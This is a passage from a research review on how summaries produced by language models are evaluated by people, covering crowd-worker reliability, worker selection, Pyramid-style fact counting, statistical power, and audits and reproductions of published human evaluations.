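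Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, found that many of the errors marked by crowd workers were not real. They had 124 Prolific workers mark errors in short hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer ones. When specialists at the travel company trivago reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no real error. The researchers had drawn equal numbers of passages from three error types, so the share in the full data could differ. They suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as false.

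Each worker also saw two planted errors as attention checks. One claimed that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of workers passed both checks, although they had approval rates above 90% and could earn a bonus. The false alarms therefore came from a mostly inattentive group. But careful selection may not be enough. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) studied other kinds of text and used workers who had passed a qualification task, yet its researchers judged only 45.3% of a sample of 108 human error markings to be correct.

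### How certain the known errors are

Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. A swapped name or an added "not" usually contradicts a particular sentence in the source, which a rater can look up. Natural errors can depend on the meaning of a whole passage. In one *STORYSUMM* example, a narrator visits the grave of a cruel mother, and three models all described the conversation there as affectionate or comforting, which no single sentence in the story confirms or rules out. A rater also has more reason to stay alert when half the summaries contain an error than when errors are rare.

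The crowd results fit this explanation. Mechanical Turk workers scored somewhat above chance on planted errors but found almost none of the natural ones in *STORYSUMM*. But the two tests used different stories and questions, and only *LONGEVAL* pointed workers to the clause in doubt. A better test would give the same raters both kinds of error.

Errors found by searching have the opposite weakness, because the search can miss some. The workers who labelled the DeFacto collection, described in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), had passed a qualification test on Mechanical Turk. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that those workers had labelled consistent. They used a language model to suggest possible errors and reviewed each suggestion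 themselves. They found errors in 128 of the summaries and dropped others as too uncertain to label, which left 284 that they still considered consistent. Anyone who tested raters against the original labels would have penalised them for catching those errors.

A method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations gives a rough idea of how many errors remain undiscovered. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. In *STORYSUMM*, the researchers flagged 43 summaries, and the sentence-by-sentence raters had already caught 24 of these, or 56%. Those raters caught 35 faulty summaries in all. If that was 56% of the total, there were about 63, close to the 60 on the final list. But this assumes that the two groups missed errors independently. Both are likely to miss subtle errors, so the true total is probably higher.

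The way a benchmark combines labels can also hide errors. *TRUE* (2022), which combines several datasets to test automatic metrics, uses a majority vote of three raters for some of them. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 35% of the time. For the *SummEval* data, *TRUE* is stricter and counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5.

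*LONGEVAL* used human-written summaries as its accurate material, but these can contain errors too. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written summaries scored between 77 and 85 out of 100 for factual consistency, below the leading language models. Liu and colleagues, however, found that human summaries of their five kinds of text scored higher than those of every model on automatic fact checks, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13.

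Such results conflict partly because studies treat outside knowledge differently. Liu and colleagues checked claims against external sources and point out that human writers often add true background on purpose, which a check against the source text alone would count as an error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used this stricter rule, so they counted a footballer's correct first name as an error if the article gave only his surname. A rater who accepted the name would have missed an error by their standard, even though the name would not have misled any reader.

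## Experiments on recruitment and task design

Researchers who can't afford experts can try to get better judgements from crowd workers by choosing them more carefully or by asking them easier questions. Zhang and colleagues tried careful selection. The Pyramid method and its successors simplify the question by replacing an overall score with a list of facts to look for.

### Selecting workers in rounds

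Zhang and colleagues began with Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Two hundred of them took a qualification test in four batches of 50.

The test started with training, in which workers read definitions of six qualities, including grammaticality, faithfulness to the article and coverage of its main points, with good and bad examples of each. They then had to explain the task in their own words. Next, they read three articles, each with one summary, and answered yes or no to whether the summary had each quality. Zhang and colleagues compared these 18 answers with their own. The last article came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which caught workers who weren't reading.

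Sixty-two workers missed that instruction, and another 112 followed it but made more than one mistake. Only 26 passed, 8 with no mistakes and 18 with one. Inattention therefore explains about a third of the failures, and most workers who followed the instruction still failed.

The pass mark was strict enough to exclude many good raters along with most poor ones. If mistakes are independent, a worker who gets 90% of such questions right has a 45% chance of making at most one mistake in 18, and a worker who gets 80% right has a 10% chance.

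Zhang and colleagues then offered the 26 workers an endurance round of ten tasks, each with one article and four summaries. Workers scored how well each summary captured the important information, from 1 to 10. Seven never started and seven more gave up, which left 12, or 6% of the original 200.

This round tested only stamina, because every worker who finished it joined the final list. One of the 12 submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute, and this worker's scores agreed poorly with everyone else's. The worker may just have read quickly, since 130 words a minute is slow, but alpha for the group rose from 0.40 to 0.45 without this person. A worker who answers at least 17 of 18 test questions correctly may still rush after the test.

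Finally, Zhang and colleagues gave the 12 workers a different job to see whether the selection had worked. Each of the 30 tasks contained a reference summary and four other summaries of the same article. On a scale of 1 to 5, workers rated how much of each summary's information was in the reference and how much of the reference's information was in the summary. All 12 accepted, and 8 finished within a week.

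### Agreement and cost after selection

In the endurance round, the 12 workers had an alpha of 0.40, while three researchers in language generation who did the same tasks had an alpha of 0.20. Zhang and colleagues also compare the best-matched pair in each group, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 for the workers and 0.27 for the researchers. This comparison favours the workers, because their best pair is chosen from 66 possible pairs and the researchers' from only three.

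The workers' higher alpha doesn't show that they were better judges than the researchers, because workers had to answer as Zhang and colleagues would to pass the qualification test. The three researchers took no such test and may have held different views about what was important.

In the last task, Zhang and colleagues compared selection with two other ways of getting consistent scores. They recruited 276 workers who met only the basic requirements, with 20 workers on each task. They then applied MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from everyone's answers, and dropped workers below a threshold. They also hired eight workers through CloudResearch, a company that vets crowd workers.

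| Raters | Alpha | Tasks covered, out of 30 | Raters per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected workers | 0.08 | 30 | 20 |
| MACE, threshold 0.5 | 0.38 | 30 | 2.4 |
| MACE, threshold 0.6 | 0.47 | 27 | 1.9 |
| MACE, threshold 0.7 | 0.75 | 18 | 1.2 |
| CloudResearch | 0.51 | 30 | 8 |
| Selected workers | 0.53 | 30 | 8 |

The selected workers were far more consistent than the unselected ones, although both groups met the same requirements for location and approval rate. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a researcher would have to average the ratings of about 13 unselected workers to match the reliability of one selected worker. Dropping workers who read too fast or did fewer than three tasks made almost no difference.

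The highest alpha in the table, 0.75, is the least useful. At the MACE threshold that produces it, only 1.2 workers per task remain, so most tasks have a single rating and alpha depends on the few that have more. Filtering with MACE also tends to keep workers who agree with others, so some rise in alpha is guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this circularity by testing workers on other summaries and selecting them before collecting these scores.

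Selection cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers selected. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the last task at $27 per selected worker, $31 per CloudResearch worker and $175 per worker left after MACE, which discards most of the ratings already paid for. The $27 evidently leaves out recruitment, which cost $64 for each of the eight who finished. With recruitment included, the cost is about $91 per worker, which is still well below MACE but about three times the cost of CloudResearch. The procedure therefore pays off only for a team that will use the same workers many times.

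The low cost also depends on low pay. The qualification test paid $1, which Zhang and colleagues calculate as $2 an hour. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, yet they write that they followed fair wage standards. Some of the 174 people who failed may have been capable raters who put little effort into the test because it paid so little. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the pay, so their results don't show whether Gillick and Liu were right that lower pay attracted more careful workers.

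### Agreement without correctness

Zhang and colleagues had experts redo 50 randomly chosen judgements from the last task. They report a rank correlation of 0.03 between the selected workers' median scores and the experts', with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The correlation was 0.10 for the workers left after MACE and 0.08 for those from CloudResearch. They conclude that the intervals are too wide to show how well the workers matched the experts, and that their procedure can't guarantee correct answers. They suggest adding a correctness check to the endurance round.

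The paper's published scores show closer agreement than it reports. The rank correlation between the selected workers and the experts, calculated from the 50 pairs of medians, is about 0.33, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.55. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the interval it reports is about as wide as ten judgements would produce. A correlation of 0.33 is still weak for workers chosen this carefully. The experts' scores were not simply unpredictable, since GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with them.

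Some individual judgements are hard to understand. One summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight," while its reference was about how few chief executives these days avoid speaking to the press. The selected workers gave a median of 5 for how much of the summary's information was in the reference, meaning all of it, and the experts gave 1. Another pair of sentences, about two red panda cubs born on the Isle of Man, differed only in whether "on" or "in" came before the island's name. The workers gave 2 for how much of the reference the summary covered, and the experts gave 5.

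In three of the 50 judgements, the workers gave a 5 where the experts gave a 1 or a 2. Without these three, the correlation rises to about 0.52. Workers may have misread the scale or mixed up the two directions of the question, and an error in handling the data is also possible. The CloudResearch workers also gave all three a 5, so their agreement with the selected workers did not show that either group was right.

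Zhang and colleagues' December 2022 preprint described finding "qualified workers" and obtaining "high-quality annotations". They changed the title for the published version, which refers to "high-agreement workers", and this is what the experiment showed. A researcher who wants correct answers also needs to test workers on the task they will do and correct their mistakes during the work, much as OpenAI did with the labellers who compared summaries for it.

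### Counting shared facts

The last task asked workers to compare two whole texts and give a single number. The Pyramid method breaks that comparison into smaller questions. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed it in 2004, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, as an alternative to the procedure then used at DUC. DUC assessors compared each summary with one reference, clause by clause, and estimated what percentage of each clause's meaning the summary expressed. Research cited in the paper found that people repeated their own earlier judgement only 82% of the time. A summary's score also depended on who had written the reference.

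The Pyramid method uses several references, each by a different writer. An annotator looks for content units, which are pieces of meaning no longer than a clause, and matches units that express the same thing in different words. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. In one set of four references about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation of two Libyans appears in all four, so it has a weight of 4. The 1991 date of the indictment appears in three, so it has a weight of 3. Most units appear in only one reference and a few appear in all of them, which gives the pyramid its shape.

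Suppose four people summarise an article about a bridge, and an annotator finds seven content units:

| Content unit | References containing it |
|---|---|
| The bridge closed on Monday | 4 |
| Inspectors found cracks in a pillar | 3 |
| Repairs will take six weeks | 3 |
| A free ferry will run | 2 |
| The bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day | 2 |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | 1 |
| The mayor apologised | 1 |

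A program's summary mentions the closure, the ferry and the opening in 1931, with a total weight of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The best possible summary with three units would have 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the score is

7 / 10 = 0.70

A summary that mentions the cracks, the opening and the apology also has three units, but scores only (3 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.50. Two different summaries can both get full marks. A summary with the top three units and the ferry scores 12 / 12, and so does one with the top three units and the number of vehicles.

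This score measures whether a summary chooses important facts, but not whether it includes enough of them. A summary that mentioned only the closure would score 4 / 4. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, therefore also define a modified score, which divides the summary's total weight by the highest total possible for a summary with as many units as the average reference. Here the references contain 16 mentions of units, an average of four each, and the four highest-weighted units have a total weight of 12. The first summary now scores 7 / 12 = 0.58, and the one-fact summary scores 4 / 12 = 0.33.

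### Dependence on the references

The reliability of a pyramid's weights depends on the sample of writers. Nenkova and colleagues tested this with ten 100-word summaries on each of three topics. They scored pairs of summaries against pyramids built from one to eight references and compared the results with those from nine-reference pyramids. They counted two scores as different only if the gap was more than 0.06.

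With one reference, the comparison gave the wrong result for 35% of pairs. It ranked the worse summary higher in 8% of the pairs that differed on the nine-reference pyramid. The overall error rate was 14% with four references and 10% with five. With four, almost none of the errors reversed the order. Nenkova and colleagues recommend using four or five references.

These error rates are probably too low, because each small pyramid shared its references with the nine-reference pyramid used as the standard. A standard built from nine new writers' summaries would have been a more demanding test.

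People could check a summary against a finished pyramid without much training. At DUC in 2005, conference participants and volunteers did this under time pressure, and on six topics two people checked the same 27 summaries. Their agreement on which units they found had an alpha between 0.49 and 0.68, but their modified scores correlated at between 0.78 and 0.95. Scores can match even when the units don't, because two people who miss different facts of equal weight give the same score. However, most of these people worked in the field, so the result doesn't show that crowd workers could do the job.

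### A version for crowd workers

Building a pyramid takes experts a long time; they found an average of 105 weighted units per topic in the 2005 and 2006 DUC data. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers both write the units and check summaries for them.

Two workers per reference each copied out eight short statements, with one important fact in each. A program removed statements that were too long or that nearly duplicated another from the same reference. This left about 13 statements per reference and 51 per topic, from which the researchers drew 32.

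Other workers then saw a program's summary with 16 of the statements and decided whether the summary supported each one. Five workers checked each statement. The researchers dropped workers who disagreed too often with the others, then used the majority answer. A summary's score was the percentage of statements it supported.

Shapira and colleagues didn't ask workers to match statements across references, which is the hardest part of building a pyramid. Statements that appear in several references are repeated in the list, which takes the place of weighting them. In the bridge example, the list would have up to 16 statements, four of them about the closure. The first summary supports 7 of the 16 (44%) and the second supports 5 (31%), so the two summaries are still ranked correctly. Merging the repeats and ignoring the weights would have given each summary 3 out of 7.

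Sampling the statements adds some error. For a summary that supports 44% of 51 statements, drawing 32 of them gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Averaged over 20 topics, this falls to about 1 point, so the method is better for comparing systems than for scoring individual summaries. Shapira and colleagues found some topics where the sample had missed important information.

They compared their system scores with the experts' original Pyramid scores, and did the same for the overall scores that expert assessors had given:

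| | Crowd Pyramid, correlation | Crowd Pyramid, rank correlation | Expert overall score, correlation | Expert overall score, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2005 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DUC 2006 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The crowd's scores correlated with the original Pyramid scores as well as the experts' overall scores did in 2005, and much better in 2006. But the comparison favours the crowd version because it uses the same references as the original Pyramid and also counts facts. An expert giving an overall score may penalise repetition or credit a good fact that no reference included, and either would lower the correlation with Pyramid scores. The results show that crowd workers can do a version of the Pyramid method, but not that their scores measure quality better than an expert's opinion.

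The method costs more than overall ratings. Writing the statements cost $4.80 per topic, and checking them cost $5.40 per summary, or $108 for a system over 20 topics. Gillick and Liu paid about 16 cents per summary for two overall ratings, so checking cost about 35 times as much. Using three workers per statement instead of five would reduce the cost, but it lowered the correlations by about 0.08 for 2006 and 0.06 for 2005.

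Shapira and colleagues also repeated the checking for eight systems from 2006. Scores changed by an average of 10%, compared with 24% for crowd workers' overall ratings in Gillick and Liu's data, which came from different workers at different rates of pay. The crowd Pyramid bases each score on far more data, with 160 yes-or-no answers per summary, so some extra stability is unsurprising. The scores would probably have changed more if the rerun had not used the same statements, but had new workers write new ones or new writers supply new references.

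### Atomic content units

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) wrote out the facts in one reference summary per article themselves, and crowd workers only checked whether other summaries contained them. They made each fact, which they call an atomic content unit, as small as they could. They weighted all units equally, so the basic score is the share of the reference's units that a summary contains.

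Writing the units took two to five minutes per reference summary and about 150 hours in all, but researchers can reuse them to evaluate new systems. The collection covers 28 systems and 2,500 texts from two news datasets and one dataset of chat conversations. The workers had passed a qualification test and earned about $12 an hour.

For one football story, the reference summary stated that Chelsea were not given a penalty after Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Oscar, who went off at half-time. The units included "David Ospina plays for Arsenal" and "Oscar is Brazilian". A worker can check whether a short summary contains either fact without having to decide what makes a summary good.

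Agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.76 for summary scores and 0.75 for single units. Liu and colleagues compare this with 0.49 for the *SummEval* crowd. A better comparison comes from their own workers, because they had people from the same pool score summaries of 100 of the news articles from 1 to 5 in three other ways:

| Question | What workers saw beside the summary | Alpha | Correlation with length |
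|---|---|---|---|
| How good is this summary? | Nothing | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Does it capture the key points? | The article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Does it contain similar information? | The reference | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Does it contain this fact? | The reference and its units | 0.76 | −0.30 |

The last column is the correlation between systems' average scores and average summary lengths. For the bottom row, this correlation uses scores with a penalty for length.

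All four groups of ratings came from workers who had passed the same test, so selection alone can't explain the high agreement in the bottom row. The easier question must explain much of it. Averaging over many units doesn't explain it, since agreement on single units was just as high. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the units have yes-or-no answers and cover more texts. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare the workers' checks with a full set of expert answers.

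### Statistical power

Liu and colleagues used their large collection to estimate statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference between two systems. They repeatedly drew samples of articles from the data, ran a significance test on each, and counted how often the test detected a difference.

Recent studies typically used 50 to 100 articles. A study of that size reached the usual target of 80% power only when the systems were more than 5 points apart on a version of ROUGE. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500, so even a study with 500 articles and three workers checking facts for each would miss about half of these differences. An easier question reduces disagreement between raters, but it doesn't change how much systems vary from article to article.

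Checking units gave more statistical power than asking workers for an overall comparison with the reference. The two questions without a reference gave even more, although agreement on them was poor. The workers' scores closely followed summary length, and the systems' average lengths ranged from 56 to 78 words. A shared preference for longer summaries would therefore separate the systems very efficiently, whether or not the longer ones were better.

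### Raters' prior tastes

The near-perfect match between scores given with and without the article, which Dai and colleagues cite, comes from this experiment. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined the scores of four workers who had each rated about 20 examples both ways. On average, a worker's scores with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' scores for the same summaries with the article. Workers' own tastes therefore predicted their judgements better than the judgements of others who had read the same article did.

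This supports the explanation that workers mostly scored how much they liked the text, though four people are a small sample. Workers might also have remembered a summary and repeated their earlier score. A preference for length is not always a bias, because a longer summary has room for more of the important points. But workers who hadn't seen the article favoured longer summaries almost as strongly as those who had, even though they couldn't know which points were important.

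The choice of question changed which system won. Liu and colleagues had workers rate four systems, including a 2022 version of GPT-3, and the reference summaries themselves:

| Summary by | No article | With article | Similarity to reference | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |
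| Reference writer | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 ranked first when workers judged without a reference summary and last when they judged with one. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human preferences may do well in open-ended evaluations by appealing to tastes that have little to do with the task.

The references may also be part of the problem. Workers who could see the article gave them the lowest score of all, and the *SummEval* experts had also rated references from the same news collection poorly. BART and BRIO had learned to write in the style of that collection by training on it, while GPT-3 had not. A system could therefore score lower on the share of units because it did not imitate poor references.

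In the football story, for example, BRIO's summary contained 77% of the reference's units and GPT-3's contained 33%. But GPT-3's summary also reported that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty, and that some thought it deserved a red card. The reference left this out, so GPT-3 got no credit for it. Workers who had the article rated GPT-3's summary 4.0 and BRIO's 3.3. A reader who wanted to know why the incident mattered might well agree with the workers.

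### What a list of facts leaves out

Splitting a summary into facts removes the connections between them. A summary of the bridge article could mention all seven units in random order and get full marks. If it reversed cause and effect by claiming that the cracks appeared because the bridge had closed, both facts would still count as present. Nenkova and colleagues intended the Pyramid score to measure only content, and they assume that somebody will evaluate the writing separately.

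The two crowd versions also don't penalize invented facts, because raters only check which facts from the reference appear in the summary. If a program added that two people had died on the bridge, its score would stay the same. The original Pyramid score would fall, because the extra fact counts towards the summary's size and has no weight, but it would fall just as much for a true fact that none of the references mentioned. Detecting invented facts requires checking clauses from the summary against the source, as Krishna and colleagues did in *LONGEVAL*.

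The versions also lose information about how important each fact is, some more than others. Four or five references give some evidence of what most writers would include. Liu and colleagues used only one reference, so in the football story "Oscar is Brazilian" counts as much as the penalty decision. Their list also includes both "David Ospina clashed with Oscar" and "David Ospina clattered Oscar", so a summary can get credit twice for the same collision. They plan to explore weighting in future work.

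Averaging over 500 articles reduces the effect of one writer's unusual choices, but it doesn't remove the effect of a habit that all the reference summaries share. Many news references are terse lists of highlights.

Counting facts also rewards length, since a longer summary has more chances to include each one. Liu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the score of any summary longer than its reference by

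e^((1 − length ratio) / α)

where the length ratio is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and α here is a setting that controls the penalty, not Krippendorff's alpha. They chose α for each dataset so that scores no longer rose with length. It was 2 for CNN/DailyMail, 5 for XSum and 0.5 for the chat conversations. A summary 40% longer than its reference therefore loses 18% of its score on CNN/DailyMail, 8% on XSum and 55% on the conversations.

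The length penalty can erase most of a system's lead. On CNN/DailyMail, the system GSum included 44.5% of the units in summaries averaging 78 words, while GLOBAL included 36.4% in summaries averaging 56 words. After the penalty, they scored 34.9 and 34.1. How much better GSum is depends on whether a reader minds the 22 extra words, and a fact-checking task can't determine that. Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating length as a separate aspect of quality.

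Later research has adopted these scores as a standard. *PreSumm* (2025) describes a model that predicts how well systems will summarise an article, with the share of matched units as the correct answer. Most systems will score low on an article with an unusual reference summary, so the model will learn to treat that article as hard to summarise, even if the systems summarised it well.

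## Audits of published evaluations and of crowd platforms

The result of an evaluation depends on who rates the summaries, how many people rate each one, what text they see and what question they answer. Readers can't judge or repeat a published evaluation unless the paper gives these details. Several research groups have reviewed large numbers of papers to count how often the details are missing.

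### Missing definitions and questions

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, searched 578 papers published from 2000 to 2019 at the main conferences on natural language generation, the study of programs that write text. They found 165 that included a human evaluation. They counted each quality a paper measured, such as grammaticality or clarity, as a separate evaluation, which gave 478 evaluations, or nearly three per paper on average.

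In 279 of the evaluations (58%), the paper didn't define the quality that raters were judging. In 311 (65%), it didn't give the question raters were asked, and in 98 (21%), it didn't name the quality. Papers almost never included the instructions to raters. For 15 evaluations, Howcroft and colleagues couldn't tell whether raters had rated the texts, ranked them or done something else.

A missing definition matters because researchers use the same word for different things. Howcroft and colleagues found 204 names for qualities and reduced them to 71 distinct qualities by working out what each paper had actually measured. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" had 10 and "coherence" had 8. A fluency score might depend only on grammar in one paper and on whether the text sounded human in another. Fifty questions also asked about two or more qualities at once, so a rater who found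 a text grammatical but unclear had to decide which mattered more.

Only 12 of the 165 papers dealt with summarisation, so these counts describe text generation in general. Summarisation had some shared definitions from DUC and TAC, so its record may be better. But Dai and colleagues give an example of two conflicting definitions of factual consistency, which suggests that summarisation has the same problem.

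### Numbers of raters and agreement scores

In 2019, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, described little agreement about how to evaluate programs that write text, and especially wide variation in how researchers use human raters. Van der Lee and others followed this with a review of 304 papers in 2021, which Iskender and colleagues cite. Two later reviews counted some of the same details:

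| Review | Papers that give the number of raters | Papers that report agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Lee and others, 2021, as cited by Iskender and colleagues | 32% (raters per item) | 19% |
| *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, 2023 | 83% | – |
| *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 2026 | 77% | 46% |

The first figure is probably so much lower because it covers a different detail. A paper might report that 30 crowd workers took part but not whether one or three of them rated each summary. The reliability of a summary's score depends on the number of raters per summary, which papers are less likely to report.

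Another figure that Iskender and colleagues cite is hard to believe. According to their citation, 92% of the papers that gave the number of raters per item used only one. That leaves about 8 of the 304 papers that reported using more than one. But 19% of all 304, or about 58, reported an agreement score, which requires at least two ratings of the same item. Either some 50 papers reported agreement without giving the number of raters per item, or the citation misstates the original finding.

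*Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers and found a median of three evaluators per study. Of the 144 papers that gave a number, 107 had five evaluators or fewer. Steen and Markert's simulations showed that when the same few people judge every text, their personal tastes can produce a significant difference between two equally good systems.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined human evaluations of long texts in papers from computational linguistics conferences. Of these papers, 98% named the qualities they measured, but 15% didn't say how many texts people judged. Few described the raters fully. Among the papers that gave some information about the raters' backgrounds, 50% used people the researchers described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the paper's own authors. Authors know the task well, but they have an interest in the result and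 may recognise their own system's output.

Researchers may also have a reason to leave out low agreement scores, since reporting them can invite awkward questions from reviewers. The published scores may therefore be better than average. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations and found that most of the data failed the usual standards for agreement. They argue that the standards are part of the problem, because people legitimately differ in how they read a text, and recommend looking at correlations as well.

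### Disagreements among the auditors

The people who carry out these audits also disagree in their judgements. Howcroft and colleagues tested their own agreement on ten papers. When nine of them independently decided which quality each evaluation had measured, their agreement (alpha) was 0.12. It was 0.19 when they worked in pairs and 0.25 among the five who agreed best with the rest. They improved their guidelines once more before the final count but did not test their agreement again.

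The count of 15 meanings for "fluency" depends partly on the auditors' interpretations, and another team might have counted 10 or 20. The counts of missing names and definitions should be more reliable, because the auditors only had to check whether each paper included them.

People who audit papers can overlook details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined how papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators. Its human readers agreed 93% of the time on the value of a paper's agreement score, with a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.90, but only 66% of the time on whether a paper reported filtering its annotations after collecting them. The coefficient for that second question was 0.19, which implies that they would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), two people read 110 papers and disagreed on whether 9 of them included a human evaluation.

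Some details that auditors count as missing are therefore probably somewhere in the paper. But Howcroft and colleagues took 25 to 30 minutes to annotate each paper, even after several rounds of practice. An ordinary reader who spends less time won't find much of that information either.

### Quality control and failed attempts

Even a complete description of the raters doesn't show whether anyone checked their work. Koto, Baldwin and Lau found that only 7 of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control. Their count, which Dai and colleagues cite, appears in their 2022 paper on FFCI, a framework for evaluating summaries automatically. Some of the other 64 teams may have checked their raters without mentioning it, so the true share could be higher than 10%.

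Researchers also rarely report failed attempts. Dai and colleagues describe one exception, a study by Gao and Wan that collected human scores for 14 systems' summaries of conversations. Five crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each system, producing all 7,000 ratings within a day. The average scores for factual consistency ranged only from 3.21 for the worst system to 3.40 for the best. Gao and Wan didn't believe that the systems were so similar, so they hired three students, who produced 4,200 ratings in about ten days.

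Gao and Wan were probably right, since Tang and colleagues' crowd ratings on CNN/DailyMail clustered in the same way. But a team that discards ratings because they look wrong is relying on its own expectations. If teams drop crowd ratings that show no difference between systems and publish the ones that favour a new system, the literature will make crowd workers look more discerning, and new systems look better, than they are. Nobody can estimate the size of this effect while most failed attempts stay unpublished.

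### Three workers and an approval rate

Some researchers still use much the same crowd design as a decade ago. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) trained small summarisation models on summaries written by larger language models. Their method ranks these summaries by counting facts that several of them share, much as the Pyramid method gives more weight to facts that appear in several references. They compared it with GPTRank, which asks a language model to rank the summaries directly.

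For the human evaluation, Wang and colleagues drew 30 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 30 from XSum. Three Mechanical Turk workers saw each article with two summaries, one from each method, in random order. They scored both summaries from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, conciseness and completeness, then chose the better one or called it a tie. Workers needed at least 500 completed tasks, an approval rate of at least 90%, and English as their main language. Fabbri and colleagues set stricter experience and approval requirements for *SummEval*, and their crowd scores were still almost useless for predicting the experts' scores. Testing workers on the task itself would have been a stronger filter.

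The new method scored higher on all three qualities, and its lead for completeness was statistically significant on both collections. On XSum, the workers' overall preferences gave it 12 wins, 12 ties and 6 losses across 30 articles (40%, 40% and 20%). These preferences are weak evidence by themselves, because if the two methods were equally good and each of the 18 decided articles were a coin toss, one or the other would win by 12 to 6 or more about 24% of the time.

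Wang and colleagues suggest that XSum has many ties because its summaries are short and harder to tell apart. Disagreement could also produce ties, since a comparison counts as a tie if one worker prefers the first summary, one prefers the second and one can't decide. An agreement score would help to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't give one in their description of the human evaluation. They also don't report how many workers took part, so a reader can't tell whether a few people did most of the 180 comparisons.

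*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) describes a way to make language models reuse pairs of adjacent words from the source. Human ratings also support one of its central claims, that this makes summaries significantly more faithful without making them less readable. Showing that readability has not fallen takes more raters and texts than showing that faithfulness has improved. A small study will usually find no significant loss of readability even if there is one, so such a result is reassuring only if the study was large enough to detect a loss that readers would care about.

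Some recent studies, such as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, screen their crowd workers much more strictly. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found that the share of papers using human evaluation for long texts had fallen over the last year, although the number of papers on the subject had grown.

### Repeating published evaluations

The most direct way to test a human evaluation is to repeat it with new raters. ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in many countries, set out to do this for published evaluations of language technology.

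In their 2023 paper *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues report that the project had trouble finding evaluations it could repeat. Only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available, and all but one of the experiments they then selected turned out to have flaws that made a repetition of doubtful value. They had planned to repeat each experiment unchanged, but decided instead to standardise each design and have two laboratories run the standardised version. This makes the two new results comparable with each other but weakens the comparison with the original, since the design has changed.

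In one of the project's experiments, reported in *Challenges in Reproducing Human Evaluation Results for Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization* (2023), Ito, Fang and colleagues repeated an evaluation of programs that summarise a conversation separately for each participant, such as a customer and a seller. The original researchers had proposed a method that takes account of how the participants' contributions relate to each other. Ito and colleagues followed the published set-up as closely as they could but did not get the same statistical results, though they found no evidence that contradicted the original conclusion. They question whether the original significance results were valid, whether the original paper described the study fully, or both.

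A repeated study can fail to reach significance without contradicting the original. Suppose a study finds that system A beats system B with p = 0.05, and that the true difference equals the observed one. An identical study with new raters and texts has about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. If the original had p = 0.01, the chance is about 73%. For an 80% chance of confirming an original result that had p = 0.05, the second team needs about twice as many judgements as the first.

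The true chances are usually lower, because significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the difference. A single failed repetition is therefore weak evidence against the original system and better evidence that the original study was too small to settle the question. A reader could have suspected this from the number of raters and texts, if the paper reported them.

In a later ReproHum study, published in 2024, Lango, Schmidtová, Balloccu and Dušek repeated an evaluation of conversation summaries several times, using raters with different levels of education, fields of study and native languages. The scores for how informative the summaries were stayed fairly consistent across these groups. The largest difference came from whether raters had a background in language processing, and a background in computer science did not have the same effect. Many studies use language-processing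 researchers as their experts, and these researchers may judge summaries by standards that even other technically trained readers don't share. Lango and colleagues also found that scores may change depending on whether raters judge one quality or several.

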